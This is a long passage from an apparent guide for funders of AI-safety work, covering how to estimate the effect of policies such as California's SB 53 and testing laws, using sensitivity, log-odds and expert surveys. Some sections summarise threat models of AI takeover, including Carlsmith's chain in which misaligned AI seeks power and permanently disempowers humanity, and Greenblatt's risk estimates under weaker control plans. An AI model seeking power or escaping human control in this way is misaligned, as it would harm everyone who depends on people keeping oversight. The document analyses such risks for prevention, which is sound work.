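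That condition may well not hold. People fight over things that affect them, so the lack of a fight is some evidence that little is at stake. Hanson concedes that some dimensions matter more than others, but he thinks a great many are important and that most of them are neglected because of how people form coalitions. His explanation is plausible for technical details that legislators find dull. It is less plausible where large companies employ specialists to read every clause of a bill, because the specialists would probably notice a dull clause that cost their company a lot of money.

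Some variables are uncontested because almost everyone agrees about them. Hardly anyone lobbies to make model weights easier to steal, so the security engineers would meet little resistance. But this agreement also raises the baseline, since developers will do some of the work without the funder.

A variable may also have opponents who haven't yet had a reason to act. *Policy Competition and Friction*, a study of how policies change, observes that the institutions in charge of a policy often resist change because of their training, their routines or a wish to protect their authority. Where no policy exists, other incumbents may be keeping it that way. A reader of *Pulling the Rope Sideways*, a LessWrong post that put Hanson's metaphor to a physical test, reported that pulling sideways on a rope tied between a stuck car and a tree works well for moving the car, and explained that neither the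 car nor the tree adjusts to counter the pull. Companies and ministries do adjust, so a funder should ask who would start to resist if the variable began to move.

*Policy Tug-O-War* acknowledges that Hanson's advice has its own drawback, because sideways proposals get less support and attention. Stein-Perlman argues that as the rest of the world tries harder to influence AI, one person's share of the influence along the same axis shrinks, but public attention also makes some kinds of work more effective. For example, legislators who are hearing about AI from their voters will be more willing to attend the institute's briefings.

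### What a law changed: California's SB 53

California passed a milder AI law after a contested one was vetoed. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, which would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest models, and then convened a working group whose June 2025 report led to SB 53. SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026 and requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, which explains how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that a company can be fined up to a million dollars each time it violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation.

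In February 2026 it was still too early to assess how laws of this kind would affect developers' practice, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). By September there was evidence about one part of it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. For each material change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn of it. The accounts failed to identify 60% of changes clearly in the three revisions before the law took effect, and 67% in the five afterwards. Zhu does not attribute the rise to the law, and eight revisions are too few to do so. Language models also did most of the coding, and no second person checked Zhu's judgements. Still, requiring developers to explain changes does not appear to have made the changes much easier to see.

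Two effects on conduct are easier to trace to regulation, because they appear in the companies' own documents. In December 2025 Anthropic issued a separate compliance framework, in which it promises a list of changes with justifications within thirty days. Zhu found the wording almost identical to the statute's. Microsoft used to review its framework every six months but now promises to do so at least every twelve, a change it made "to align with regulatory obligations". The minimum under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is one review every twelve months. Microsoft had been exceeding that minimum and seems to have adopted it as its new standard. This is the kind of compensating reaction that *r* represents, and an estimate that counted only the companies below the minimum would miss it.

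Zhu's evidence also suggests that a different rule, a legal duty to publish marked-up copies of revisions, could bring the share of hidden changes close to zero. Anthropic publishes copies of most of its revisions with every alteration marked. In the one such revision that Zhu traced, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while the accompanying written summaries did not clearly identify two of them. Under such a duty, readers would still have to work out which alterations mattered. Few people hold strong views about marked-up copies, so the duty is a good candidate for a sideways pull if visible revisions make developers behave more safely.

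### A vaccine held back for three decades

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that people can affect the pace of technology, and lists valuable technologies that they have held back over worries about safety or ethics. The clearest case concerns strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. The American medicines regulator, the FDA, banned human trials of vaccines against it from the 1970s until the 2000s, so a single agency stopped trials in the world's largest drug market for about thirty years.

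The ban may have delayed a vaccine by less time than it lasted. The science might have failed anyway, in which case the ban delayed very little, and researchers in other countries remained free to try. It was also unusually easy for the FDA to hold back development, because companies already needed its permission for every trial, and many of the deaths were in poor countries where a vaccine would have earned little. AI developers need no such permission to start training a model, and they expect to earn a great deal.

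Grace's example of human cloning and genetic modification is closer to AI in one respect, because a country that pursued them might gain an advantage over others. Almost all countries have held back without an explicit agreement, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes. Much of this restraint seems to come from strong moral disapproval, which AI does not yet attract.

Progress can also be slow when nobody is trying to stop it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. More broadly, Grace criticizes people who worry about AI for treating every force as either zero or unlimited, as if a regulation that misses some dangerous projects were worthless and any commercial incentive would defeat any deterrent. These forces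 are finite, and a funder can try to estimate them.

Grace chose cases where restraint succeeded, so we can't use the list to estimate how often it succeeds. A funder would also need cases where it failed. *Advanced AI governance* points to research on both.

### Signs of an overestimate

Some warning signs are visible before anyone has done a careful estimate:

- The proposal gives today's value and a target but no baseline, so it may take credit for a trend.
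- The evidence of success consists of paperwork. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) found 1,394 model descriptions on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, that named the European Union's AI Act. Of these, 1,128 mostly said who was responsible for complying and did not explain how. *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) makes a similar complaint about SB 53, which in its view secures disclosure of what companies intend without verifying what they do.
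- The people who would have to change agree very quickly. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American state bills by a Washington think tank, found that the most far-reaching ones failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. A bill's chance of passing and the change it would make if passed often pull against each other, so it is a mistake to take the first from a mild version and the second from a strict one.
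- The plan works on one organisation when several could supply the same thing. This applies to a single developer's hacking cuts, and also to export controls on chips if the buyers can get them elsewhere.
- The estimate has no end date. CSIS notes that the American government wants a federal framework that would override state laws, so a funder who backs a state law should ask how many years it is likely to survive.

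## Testing how much good outcomes depend on it

On the invented figures above, the policy institute's ten-million-dollar campaign would raise the share of frontier models that independent evaluators test by an expected half a percentage point. The value of that increase depends on sensitivity, which here is the change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe for each percentage point of testing. Suppose that testing every frontier model instead of none would raise that chance from 80% to 90%, and that each point of testing contributes equally. The sensitivity is then 0.1 percentage points, so the campaign would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe by an expected 0.05 percentage points, which is a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing one.

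*Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* argues that people should look at the probability that they will influence the outcome for the better. By that standard, a funder has a very good reason to spend money on a 2% risk that a cheap measure would remove, but no reason to spend it on a 50% risk that nobody can change. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the panic that spread online when millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. Donors often treat such estimates as the reason to give, but the estimates don't show how much a donation would reduce the risk.

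### Everything else rarely stays fixed

Sensitivity can mean the effect of a variable with all else fixed, or its effect after everything else has responded. Suppose ten more points of testing would add one percentage point to the chance of avoiding catastrophe if nothing else changed. Some developers then dismiss their internal testers, because outsiders now do the work, and this costs 0.4 points. Insurers read the test results and insist on repairs, which adds 0.1. The total effect is 0.7 points. In general,

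total effect = direct effect + the sum, over the other variables, of (how far each one moves × its own sensitivity).

The funder should use the total effect, since that is what will happen. The direct effect is still useful to know because someone may be able to prevent a harmful response, for instance by requiring internal testing in the same law. The fraction *r* from the last section accounts for responses that reduce the share of models tested, such as a company relabeling a new model as an update. It doesn't account for a company dismissing its own testers, which leaves that share unchanged but reduces the benefit of each percentage point.

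Some variables matter almost entirely through their indirect effects. The date when AI research becomes fully automated is one example, because so much else differs with it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which this happens by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 world, one of today's leading American companies very probably automates AI research first, capabilities then rise fast, and most governments have hardly begun to use AI. In the 2045 world, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, institutions have had decades to get used to AI, and takeoff is probably slower.

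But a policy that delayed AI would not cause all of those differences. One of Forethought's reasons for expecting a slower takeoff in the later worlds is that each improvement in AI may be hard or expensive to make, which would cause both the late arrival and the slow takeoff. A law that postpones AI does not make the improvements harder. A funder who estimated the law's effect by comparing the 2027 world with the 2035 world would wrongly credit it with a slower takeoff.

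### Thresholds and saturation

So far each point of testing has counted equally, which is seldom realistic. The invented figures below give the chance of avoiding catastrophe under three assumptions about which models go untested.

| Share of frontier models tested | Evaluators choose at random | Evaluators start with the riskiest | Developers withhold the riskiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
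| 60% | 86% | 89% | 80.5% |
| 85% | 88.5% | 89.7% | 81.5% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Over the full range, testing adds ten points in every column, but the institute's law would only raise the share from 60% to 85%. If evaluators choose models at random, that adds 2.5 points. If they start with the riskiest models, it adds 0.7 points, because most of the benefit has already been gained by 60%. If developers withhold the riskiest models, it adds one point, because most of the benefit comes from testing the last 15%. A narrower law covering that 15% would then add 8.5 points.

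Often nobody knows where a threshold is. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* recommends spreading belief smoothly over a logarithmic scale of difficulty in such cases. Someone very unsure might put no more than a 30% chance on the difficulty lying between any amount and ten times that amount. Suppose a funder puts exactly 30% on a safety problem needing between 10 and 100 million dollars, spread evenly on that scale. Raising the total from 10 to 20 million has a 9% chance of crossing the threshold, because a doubling covers about 30% of the distance to a factor of ten. Raising it from 90 to 100 million has only a 1.4% chance. A funder who doesn't know where the threshold is can therefore expect steadily diminishing returns, even though the actual benefit comes all at once when the total crosses it.

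### Why effort counts for most near even odds

Stein-Perlman's rule, that work is most effective when success and failure are about equally likely, combines a threshold at one end with saturation at the other. The assumption behind it, that each unit of effort *E* adds a fixed amount *α* to the logarithm of the odds, can be written as

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *B* + *αE*,

where *p* is the current chance of success and *B* describes the situation without the effort. The left side changes with *p* at the rate 1/*p* + 1/(1 − *p*), which equals 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)). Turning this round, a small change in the log-odds changes *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much. The gain from a unit of effort is therefore

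*αp*(1 − *p*).

Dividing this by *α*/4, its value at even odds, gives the 4*p*(1 − *p*) quoted earlier. This is 36% when *p* is 10% or 90%, and about 4% when *p* is 1% or 99%.

These percentages hold for small amounts of effort. An effort big enough to double the odds would raise a 50% chance to 66.7%, a 10% chance to 18.2% and a 1% chance to 2%. The gain at 10% is about half the gain at 50%, which is more than the rule predicts, because as *p* rises from 10%, further effort has a larger effect. A ten-million-dollar grant is unlikely to double the odds.

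The rule helps explain why two people can agree about how much some research achieves and still disagree about how valuable it is. Suppose they both think that a new technique halves the odds of catastrophe. Someone who started at a 20% risk now puts it at 11%, a fall of nine points, while someone who started at 99% now puts it at 98%, a fall of one point.

Stein-Perlman chose this curve partly because it is simple. On one reading, success requires some unknown amount of preparation, and *p* is the chance that the world has prepared enough. Stein-Perlman weakly suspects that the true distribution has heavier tails, so that extreme requirements are more likely than the curve implies. Compared with effort at even odds, effort when *p* is near 0 or 1 would then achieve even less. With the Cauchy distribution, a standard heavy-tailed curve, effort at *p* = 10% achieves about 10% as much as at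 even odds, and effort at 1% achieves about 0.1% as much. This is because a 1% chance then means that the world is so far from ready that slightly more preparation hardly matters.

### Even odds that effort cannot shift

Someone who puts the chance of success at 50% may think the outcome is still open, or that it is already settled but they don't know how. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) gives the example of a bill before a city council. In one case, the members are undecided, and lobbying could easily tip the vote. In the other, the mayor has already decided and the members will follow, but the campaigner doesn't know what the mayor chose. The campaigner would give the bill a 50% chance in both cases, but lobbying is much less useful in the second.

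Stein-Perlman's warning about worlds that may be either 1% or 99% doomed is an extreme case of this, and Forethought gives the general formula. If *m* is the average of *p* over everything one thinks possible, the expected effect of effort is proportional to

*m*(1 − *m*) − Var(*p*),

where Var(*p*), the variance, measures how widely the possible values of *p* spread around *m*. For an even mix of 1% and 99%, *m* is 0.5 and the variance is 0.49², or 0.2401. Subtracting that from 0.25 leaves 0.0099, about 4% of the value for a true 50%.

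Less extreme uncertainty reduces the effect of effort much less. If every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the variance is 1/12, and effort keeps two thirds of its effect. Effort keeps half its effect under the Jeffreys prior, a standard starting point for an unknown probability that puts more weight near 0 and 1. Forethought applied the formula to the chance that humanity, if it survives, reaches a mostly great future. Its best-guess distribution put most of the weight very close to zero, and the uncertainty reduced the expected effect of work by about 60%. Forethought found it striking that such penalties were so small, given that the outcome looked nearly settled under its own distribution.

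The formula assumes that a unit of effort moves the log-odds by the same amount whatever *p* is, which could easily be false. In a world where alignment is nearly impossible, for example, a year of research may not move the log-odds at all. The result also depends on what counts as one scenario. Stein-Perlman doubts that "human-level AI in 2030" can be treated as a single world, because it may include both nearly safe and nearly lost futures, and because work aimed at 2030 would be almost as useful if the AI came in 2031.

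### Asking people and comparing scenarios

The most direct way to estimate sensitivity is to ask informed people for conditional probabilities. The funder could ask for the chance of avoiding catastrophe if a law raised the testing share to 85%, and again if no law passed and it stayed at 60%. Naming the law as the cause discourages people from imagining a world that is more careful in every other way too. Each person should answer both questions, because if each answered only one, their disagreement about the overall danger could hide the law's effect. Suppose one specialist puts the chance at 88% without the law and 90.5% with it, and another puts it at 40% and 42%. They disagree by almost fifty points about the danger, but they estimate similar benefits from the law, 2.5 points and 2 points.

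Comparing whole scenarios gives bigger differences that are harder to interpret. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes plans for situations with progressively less will to address this risk. In Plan D, a small team inside an AI company has a limited share of the company's computing power to use for reducing it. Plan E is for a world with almost no dedicated effort. Greenblatt estimates that the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, rises from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E.

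The difference is 68 points over four steps, or an average of 17 points a step, which suggests that outcomes are extremely sensitive to political and institutional will. A funder can't take 17 points as the value of a step, though, because the scenarios differ in many ways at once, and the number covers everything that tends to accompany greater will. Also, no single grant moves the world a full step. Greenblatt himself advises working mainly on Plans C and D, although Plan A has by far the lowest risk.

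### Carlsmith's six premises

A third method is to break the outcome into a chain of steps and examine what each contributes. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did this for the danger that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The systems he considered outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy, make plans, and understand how having power would help them. Carlsmith gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

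| Premise | Probability | Fall in overall risk from a one-point cut | Relative effect of equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People are able to build such systems | 65% | 0.08 points | 0.35 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 0.06 points | 0.20 |
| 3. Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 0.13 points | 0.60 |
| 4. Some misaligned ones seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 0.08 points | 0.35 |
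| 5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 0.13 points | 0.60 |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 0.05 points | 0.05 |

The six probabilities multiply to 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounded to 5%. A 10% relative cut in any one of them therefore cuts the product by 10%, or about half a percentage point. Reducing premise 3 from 40% to 36% lowers the product as much as reducing premise 2 from 80% to 72%. The calculation alone gives no reason to prefer one premise to another, so the choice depends on which probabilities someone can lower.

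The last two columns, which are not Carlsmith's, show that which premise is most worth reducing depends on how the change is measured. A cut of one percentage point lowers the overall probability most when made to premise 3 or 5, because one point is a larger fraction of 40% than of 95%. The final column assumes that equal effort shifts the log-odds of every premise by the same amount. By the *p*(1 − *p*) rule, effort then cuts a premise with probability *x* by a fraction proportional to 1 − *x*, so work on premise 3 or 5 lowers the overall probability twelve times as much as work on premise 6.

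Effort is unlikely to affect every premise equally. Alignment research affects premise 3, caution among developers affects premise 4, and the ability to detect and stop a misbehaving system affects premise 5. Premise 6 is largely a judgement about what would be valuable in a world that people no longer controlled, so a grant could do little to change it.

One intervention can also change the probabilities of two premises. Suppose a new technique lowers the probability of premise 3 by 10% but makes companies less careful, which raises the probability of premise 4 by 5%. The technique's total effect is to lower the product by 5.5%.

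Other chains work the same way. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (Howes, 2021) discusses a model by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg in which the chance that a disaster causes human extinction is the chance that it starts, multiplied by the chance that it then grows, and so on. Each factor is the chance of getting through one layer of defence, so halving any factor halves the risk of extinction.

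Carlsmith acknowledged that the numbers are unstable. Low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. People may also be reluctant to give very high probabilities, in which case every extra premise lowers the product. As a check, he compressed the argument into three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The 10% rule holds however the argument is divided, so splitting a topic into two premises doesn't make it more important.

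The product is also a lower bound, because a catastrophe could come about without all six premises. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. If a 10% cut in one premise didn't affect those scenarios, it would reduce the total by 7 or 8%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. With that estimate, the same relative cut would lower the total by at least a full percentage point, twice as much as before, but the case for choosing one premise over another is unchanged.

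### When avoiding takeover is not enough

So far, an outcome has counted as good if it avoids catastrophe. Some people set a higher standard, because humanity could keep control of AI and still end up with a future far worse than it could have been, for example under a permanent dictatorship. Forethought's study of timelines accounts for this by multiplying *P*, the chance of avoiding AI takeover, by *F*, the value of the future if we do avoid it, on a scale where a near-best future is worth 1. The value of increasing either quantity is therefore the size of the increase times the other quantity.

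Two Forethought researchers, Mia and Will, estimated *F* for each of the three dates. They treated *F* as the probability of clearing four hurdles, each conditional on clearing the earlier ones.

| Hurdle | Mia: 2027, 2035, 2045 | Will: 2027, 2035, 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| No group of under 20 people controls nearly everything | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe, such as a war or pandemic | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
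| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with people who disagree | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
| *F*, as published | 0.21, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.043 |

(Mia's figures for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16.) Both researchers give 2035 the highest value. The main drawback of 2027 is a greater risk that a few people seize power during a fast takeoff. The main drawback of 2045 is that authoritarian governments, especially China's, are likely to have more influence. Preventing a takeover is worth 29% more in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world on Mia's figures, and 54% more on Will's. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in 2035 would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in 2027. Forethought cautions that estimates made on another day could easily have put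 2027 first.

The level of *F* matters when comparing different kinds of work. Suppose *P* is 80%. For someone who cares only about preventing takeover, raising *F* is worth nothing. For someone who shares the wider goal, one point of *F* is worth nearly four times as much as one point of *P* on Mia's estimate of 0.21, and about eighteen times as much on Will's 0.044, although low probabilities are also hard to raise. If equal effort moves the log-odds of both equally far, work on *F* beats work on *P* by a factor of (1 − *F*)/(1 − *P*), which is about four on Mia's estimate and nearly five on Will's. Forethought's adjustment for uncertainty would roughly halve that lead, based on the view that we know less about what makes a future great than about what lets people survive.

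The wider goal also changes which timeline to plan for. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, had argued that, other things equal, people should favour risks that might come early, since more people will work on the later ones and extra work brings diminishing returns. Forethought accepts that early scenarios are more neglected but sets other considerations against this. The resources of the effective altruism community have grown by 10 to 25% a year, and eight more years at that pace would multiply them by between two and six. Strategic understanding should improve as well. Its conclusions differ by type of work:

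- People who can start work on preventing takeover now probably have the most leverage if AI research is automated within a few years.
- Funders trying to prevent takeover should look closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a hurry.
- Work to improve the future beyond avoiding takeover probably has the most leverage if automation is more than ten years away, since humanity is then more likely to keep control and benefit from the improvement.

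The advice to funders depends on the size of the budget. A funder can spend ten million dollars quickly if a competent team is ready to use it, so the funder in the example is in much the same position as the people who can start now. The proposals differ more in how soon they could take effect. A testing law that takes a year to come into force would do almost nothing in the 2027 scenario, whereas the security engineers could start next month. The comparison also leaves out how likely each date is. Stein-Perlman would weight each scenario by its probability, so a funder who gives the 2027 scenario a 10% chance and the 2035 scenario 40% should favour work suited to 2027 only if it would achieve more than four times as much there as the alternative would in 2035.

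## Testing whether we know which direction is good

The first section's formula assumed that pushing a variable the wrong way does as much harm as pushing it the right way does good, but the two often differ in size. Take the law that would make independent evaluators test more models before release. It might expose dangers in time, or it might give false reassurance. Let *q* be the chance that raising the share of tested models helps, *a* the gain per point of testing if it helps, and *b* the loss per point if it does harm. The expected effect of raising the variable by one unit is

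*qa* − (1 − *q*)*b*.

This is zero when *qa* = *b* − *qb*, which gives a break-even point of

*q* = *b*/(*a* + *b*).

If *a* and *b* are equal, the break-even point is 50%, and the expected effect is *a*(2*q* − 1), as in the earlier formula. If false reassurance would do half as much harm as good testing would do good, the break-even point falls to a third, so a funder who thinks the law has a 40% chance of helping should still want it. If the harm would be four times the gain, the funder should oppose the law unless they are more than 80% sure it would help.

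A change that is probably good can still be harmful in expectation. For example, a change with an 80% chance of raising the probability of avoiding catastrophe by one percentage point, and a 20% chance of lowering it by five, has an expected effect of −0.2 percentage points.

Real effects vary in size, so *a* is the average gain over the cases where raising the variable helps, and *b* is the average loss over the cases where it harms. Someone who can estimate the average effect over all cases doesn't need the formula. It is still useful in an argument, because two people who disagree about a law may find that they have the same *q* and differ only about how bad false reassurance would be.

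### Effects that pull in opposite directions

People can be nearly certain whether each effect of a change is good or bad and still not know whether the total is good. Suppose the policy institute's briefings would add three percentage points to the chance of avoiding catastrophe, because legislators would write better safety laws. They would also subtract two points, because some legislators would conclude only that AI is powerful and vote for subsidies. The net effect is a gain of one point. If each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point, the error in the net effect has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points. The chance that the briefings help is only 76%.

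The institute might do better to change the briefings than to spend a long time weighing the two effects more exactly. If the briefings focused less on what AI can do and more on how a developer might lose control of it, the harmful effect might shrink to half a point, with an error of a quarter of a point. The chance that the briefings help would then be 99%.

### A sign that depends on another variable

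A change can be good in one kind of world and bad in another. Karnofsky gives an example in *detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century*. Some people want developers to be more cautious. Others want powerful AI to end up in "the right hands", meaning the companies or governments most likely to use it wisely. Most ways of helping the right hands win also speed AI up and intensify the race, which makes demanding safety measures harder to adopt. Most ways of promoting caution make the right hands less likely to win. The people who respond to a plea for caution are disproportionately the ones we would want to win, and they may lose their lead by slowing down.

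Karnofsky thinks the choice depends heavily on how difficult alignment is. The invented figures below illustrate this. They give the change, in percentage points, in the chance of a good outcome, which here means that people keep control of AI and those who hold power use it well.

| | Alignment is hard | Alignment is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign for caution | +4 | −1 |
| Help the most trusted developer | −3 | +2 |

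If *h* is the chance that alignment is hard, the campaign has an expected effect of 4*h* − (1 − *h*), or 5*h* − 1. Helping the developer has an expected effect of 2 − 5*h*. The campaign is worth running if *h* is above 20%, and the developer is worth helping if *h* is below 40%. Between those values both have a positive expected effect, and the campaign's is larger once *h* passes 30%. Two funders who agree on every number in the table should still fund opposing projects if one puts *h* at 10% and the other at 60%.

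Finding out which is right would be valuable, but Karnofsky was troubled that he could not easily describe even a hypothetical experiment whose result would substantially change his view of the difficulty. He knew of fewer than ten people trying to produce research that would change readers' opinions on it. He expected the question to become clearer as AI advanced, though it might stay ambiguous for a long time.

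Some people already consider the evidence sufficient. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, argues in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that nobody knows how to ensure that advanced AI has goals compatible with human survival. It concludes that humanity should not build systems that could cause extinction without "justified confidence in a positive outcome". For anyone who accepts this, helping the most trusted developer is a mistake, because the developer's good intentions won't help if it can't control its system.

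Whether a change is good or bad can also depend on two variables at once. One example is a plan for the United States and its allies to take over their leading AI companies and race for a decisive lead. The case for this plan is strongest if alignment is fairly easy and powerful AI is less than five years away, because there is then little time to negotiate and the main danger is that someone else misuses the technology. If powerful AI is twenty years away, the same plan would start an arms race early, even though international rules might have had time to work. If alignment is very hard, the lead doesn't help because the winner can't control what it has built, and a worldwide moratorium looks better. But with several decades available, ordinary regulation might leave enough time for a breakthrough even if alignment is very hard.

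A government unsure about both variables can ask which plan would be easiest to abandon. Countries that start with shared rules can later tighten them into a moratorium, or start racing if the rules fail. A country that starts by racing will find it harder to win its rivals' trust. Countries could replace a moratorium with shared rules, but AI might then advance very suddenly if factories had kept making better chips in the meantime. This favours starting with shared rules, unless powerful AI is so close that there will probably be no time to change plans.

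### A best value in the middle

Many variables can be too low or too high. Suppose a law sets how many days evaluators have to test a model before its release. Evaluators would find nothing if they had no days, and developers would move abroad or use their models only in secret if the wait were ten years. As a simple approximation, the benefit falls short of its maximum by *c*(*v* − *v*\*)², where *v* is the number of days, *v*\* is the best number, and *c* is a positive constant. Adding a day helps when *v* is below *v*\* and harms when it is above.

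We may know which direction is good without knowing *v*\*. Suppose evaluators now have 10 days, and three specialists think the best number is 60, 90 and 180. Their estimates differ by up to a factor of three, but all of them should support an increase. In this model, a move is an improvement if it ends closer to the best value than it began. All three would therefore consider going from 10 days to 90 an improvement, even though the specialist who favors 60 thinks 90 is too many. That specialist would be indifferent between 10 days and 110, since both are 50 days from 60, and would prefer 10 days to anything above 110.

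Whether it is better to increase or decrease a variable depends partly on its current value. A successful campaign can move the variable far enough that pushing it further is no longer good, so a funder who backs "more testing time" should decide in advance at what amount of testing time to stop and reassess.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, use directions to get round disagreements about values. They call this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for a space with an arrow at each point. The points are different political and moral positions, and the arrows show how the prospect of machines far more intelligent than people should shift each one. For example, people disagree about how much weight governments should give to economic equality. Someone using this approach might conclude that, however much weight people give it now,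 they should give it a certain amount more, or think about it differently, in a world with such machines.

The method works only if the arrows form a pattern. The authors concede that if every ideology needed its own arrow, the result would be no more than a lookup table, but they think there are some patterns. For instance, most people have reason to put more weight than usual on preventing failures of global coordination, because a race to build superintelligence could lead developers to neglect safety.

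People can agree that AI is a reason to raise the ideal value of a variable and still disagree about whether to raise its current value. Suppose one minister thinks a government should normally spend $1 billion a year on research into technological risks, and another thinks it should spend $5 billion. Both accept that AI is a reason to add $3 billion, so their ideal figures become $4 billion and $8 billion. If the government currently spends $2 billion, both want an increase, but if it spends $6 billion, the first wants a cut and the second an increase. Agreement about how AI shifts the ideal settles which way to push only when everyone's new ideal is on the same side of the current value.

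Bostrom and colleagues also exclude advice that nobody would want everybody to follow. If superintelligence gave two countries stronger reasons to harm each other, the advice to both would be to "put greater emphasis on attacking each other", which neither would welcome. "Help the right hands to win" has a similar weakness, because people who follow it will back different actors. Bostrom and colleagues do allow that it might sometimes be better for one actor to gain a decisive advantage, if that actor could stabilise the world when coordination was about to fail.

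### How much specialists disagree

If well-informed people disagree about which direction is good, a funder should hesitate to be 90% sure. Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2021), gave the best-known report of such disagreement in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with veterans of the field, and found "very little consensus" about which ones were better than doing nothing. The veterans also disagreed on more basic questions, such as whether faster AI progress raises or lowers the risk of existential catastrophe, and whether anyone could robustly align a broadly superhuman system built with methods like today's. Muehlhauser thought there might be even less consensus than a few years earlier, partly because there were more veterans and so more views.

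Open Philanthropy kept making grants. It funded research into which goals were worth pursuing, scholarships, professional networks, and training for people who might later have influence. It also supported a few goals it had come to think were clearly good, including particular lines of alignment research and greater awareness of how hard it is to be sure a complex AI system is safe. Muehlhauser noted that a funder doesn't need expert consensus before committing large sums to a goal, although he took the lack of consensus as a sign that the questions were hard.

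One reader of the post suspected that people hadn't tried very hard. The reader had seen little sign of basic steps, such as listing plausible goals or running exercises to build consensus, and expected such work to be reasonably tractable. Rethink Priorities took one of those steps with its 2022 survey. Respondents judged the 53 goals and described their "theory of victory", their main plan for how humanity could get through the development of powerful AI with lasting good results. They also estimated the risk of existential catastrophe from AI and when transformative AI would arrive. Analysts can use these answers to check whether people who dislike a goal expect transformative AI sooner or have a different plan.

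Rethink Priorities did not include the results in its public announcement. It put a summary in a shared folder with a policy on how readers may share the information. At first people had to request access, but by July 2023 anyone with the link could open it.

Someone might also feel lukewarm about funding a goal because it could do harm, would achieve little or already has enough money, and the survey's main question combines these reasons. The answers are dated too, since the survey preceded the release of ChatGPT. A member of the team later commented on Rethink Priorities' announcement that this and other events had opened up new chances to influence policy, so the list of goals might seem to have odd omissions.

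A much larger survey of researchers who had published at leading AI venues, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), did include a question about direction. In 2023, participants said what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, assuming that a change of speed would affect all projects equally. About 35% preferred slower progress, 39% preferred faster, and 27% chose the current speed (the figures are rounded). Only 5% chose "much slower", while 16% chose "much faster". There was more agreement about AI safety research, which 70% of those asked thought society should give a higher priority than it does now.

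Some of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had limited exposure to basic ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew the least about these ideas were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about safety may make people more concerned, but people who are already concerned are also more likely to study it. Unfamiliarity can't explain the disagreement among Muehlhauser's veterans, who had been discussing these questions for years.

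There is more agreement about specific safety practices. In 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI sent 92 experts from leading AI companies, universities and civil society 50 statements about what those companies should do. On average, 85.2% of the 51 who replied agreed with each statement. It is easier to agree that a company should assess a model before releasing it than to agree about whether AI should arrive sooner, partly because a narrow practice has fewer side effects to argue about. But the respondents didn't have to consider what a funder would have to do to bring a practice about, which could have side effects of its own.

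Agreement can also come from how a statement is worded. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which people answer in rounds and see a summary of the group's views between rounds. The experts thought that 18 of 24 risks from AI each had more than a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe between 2025 and 2030, defined by thresholds such as a million deaths or $100 billion of losses. They also judged that pragmatic interventions and sensible regulation could reduce the worst risks. This is an encouraging sign that regulation can help, but hardly anyone opposes regulation they consider sensible, so it does little to help a funder decide whether a particular bill is good.

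### Robustness against expected value

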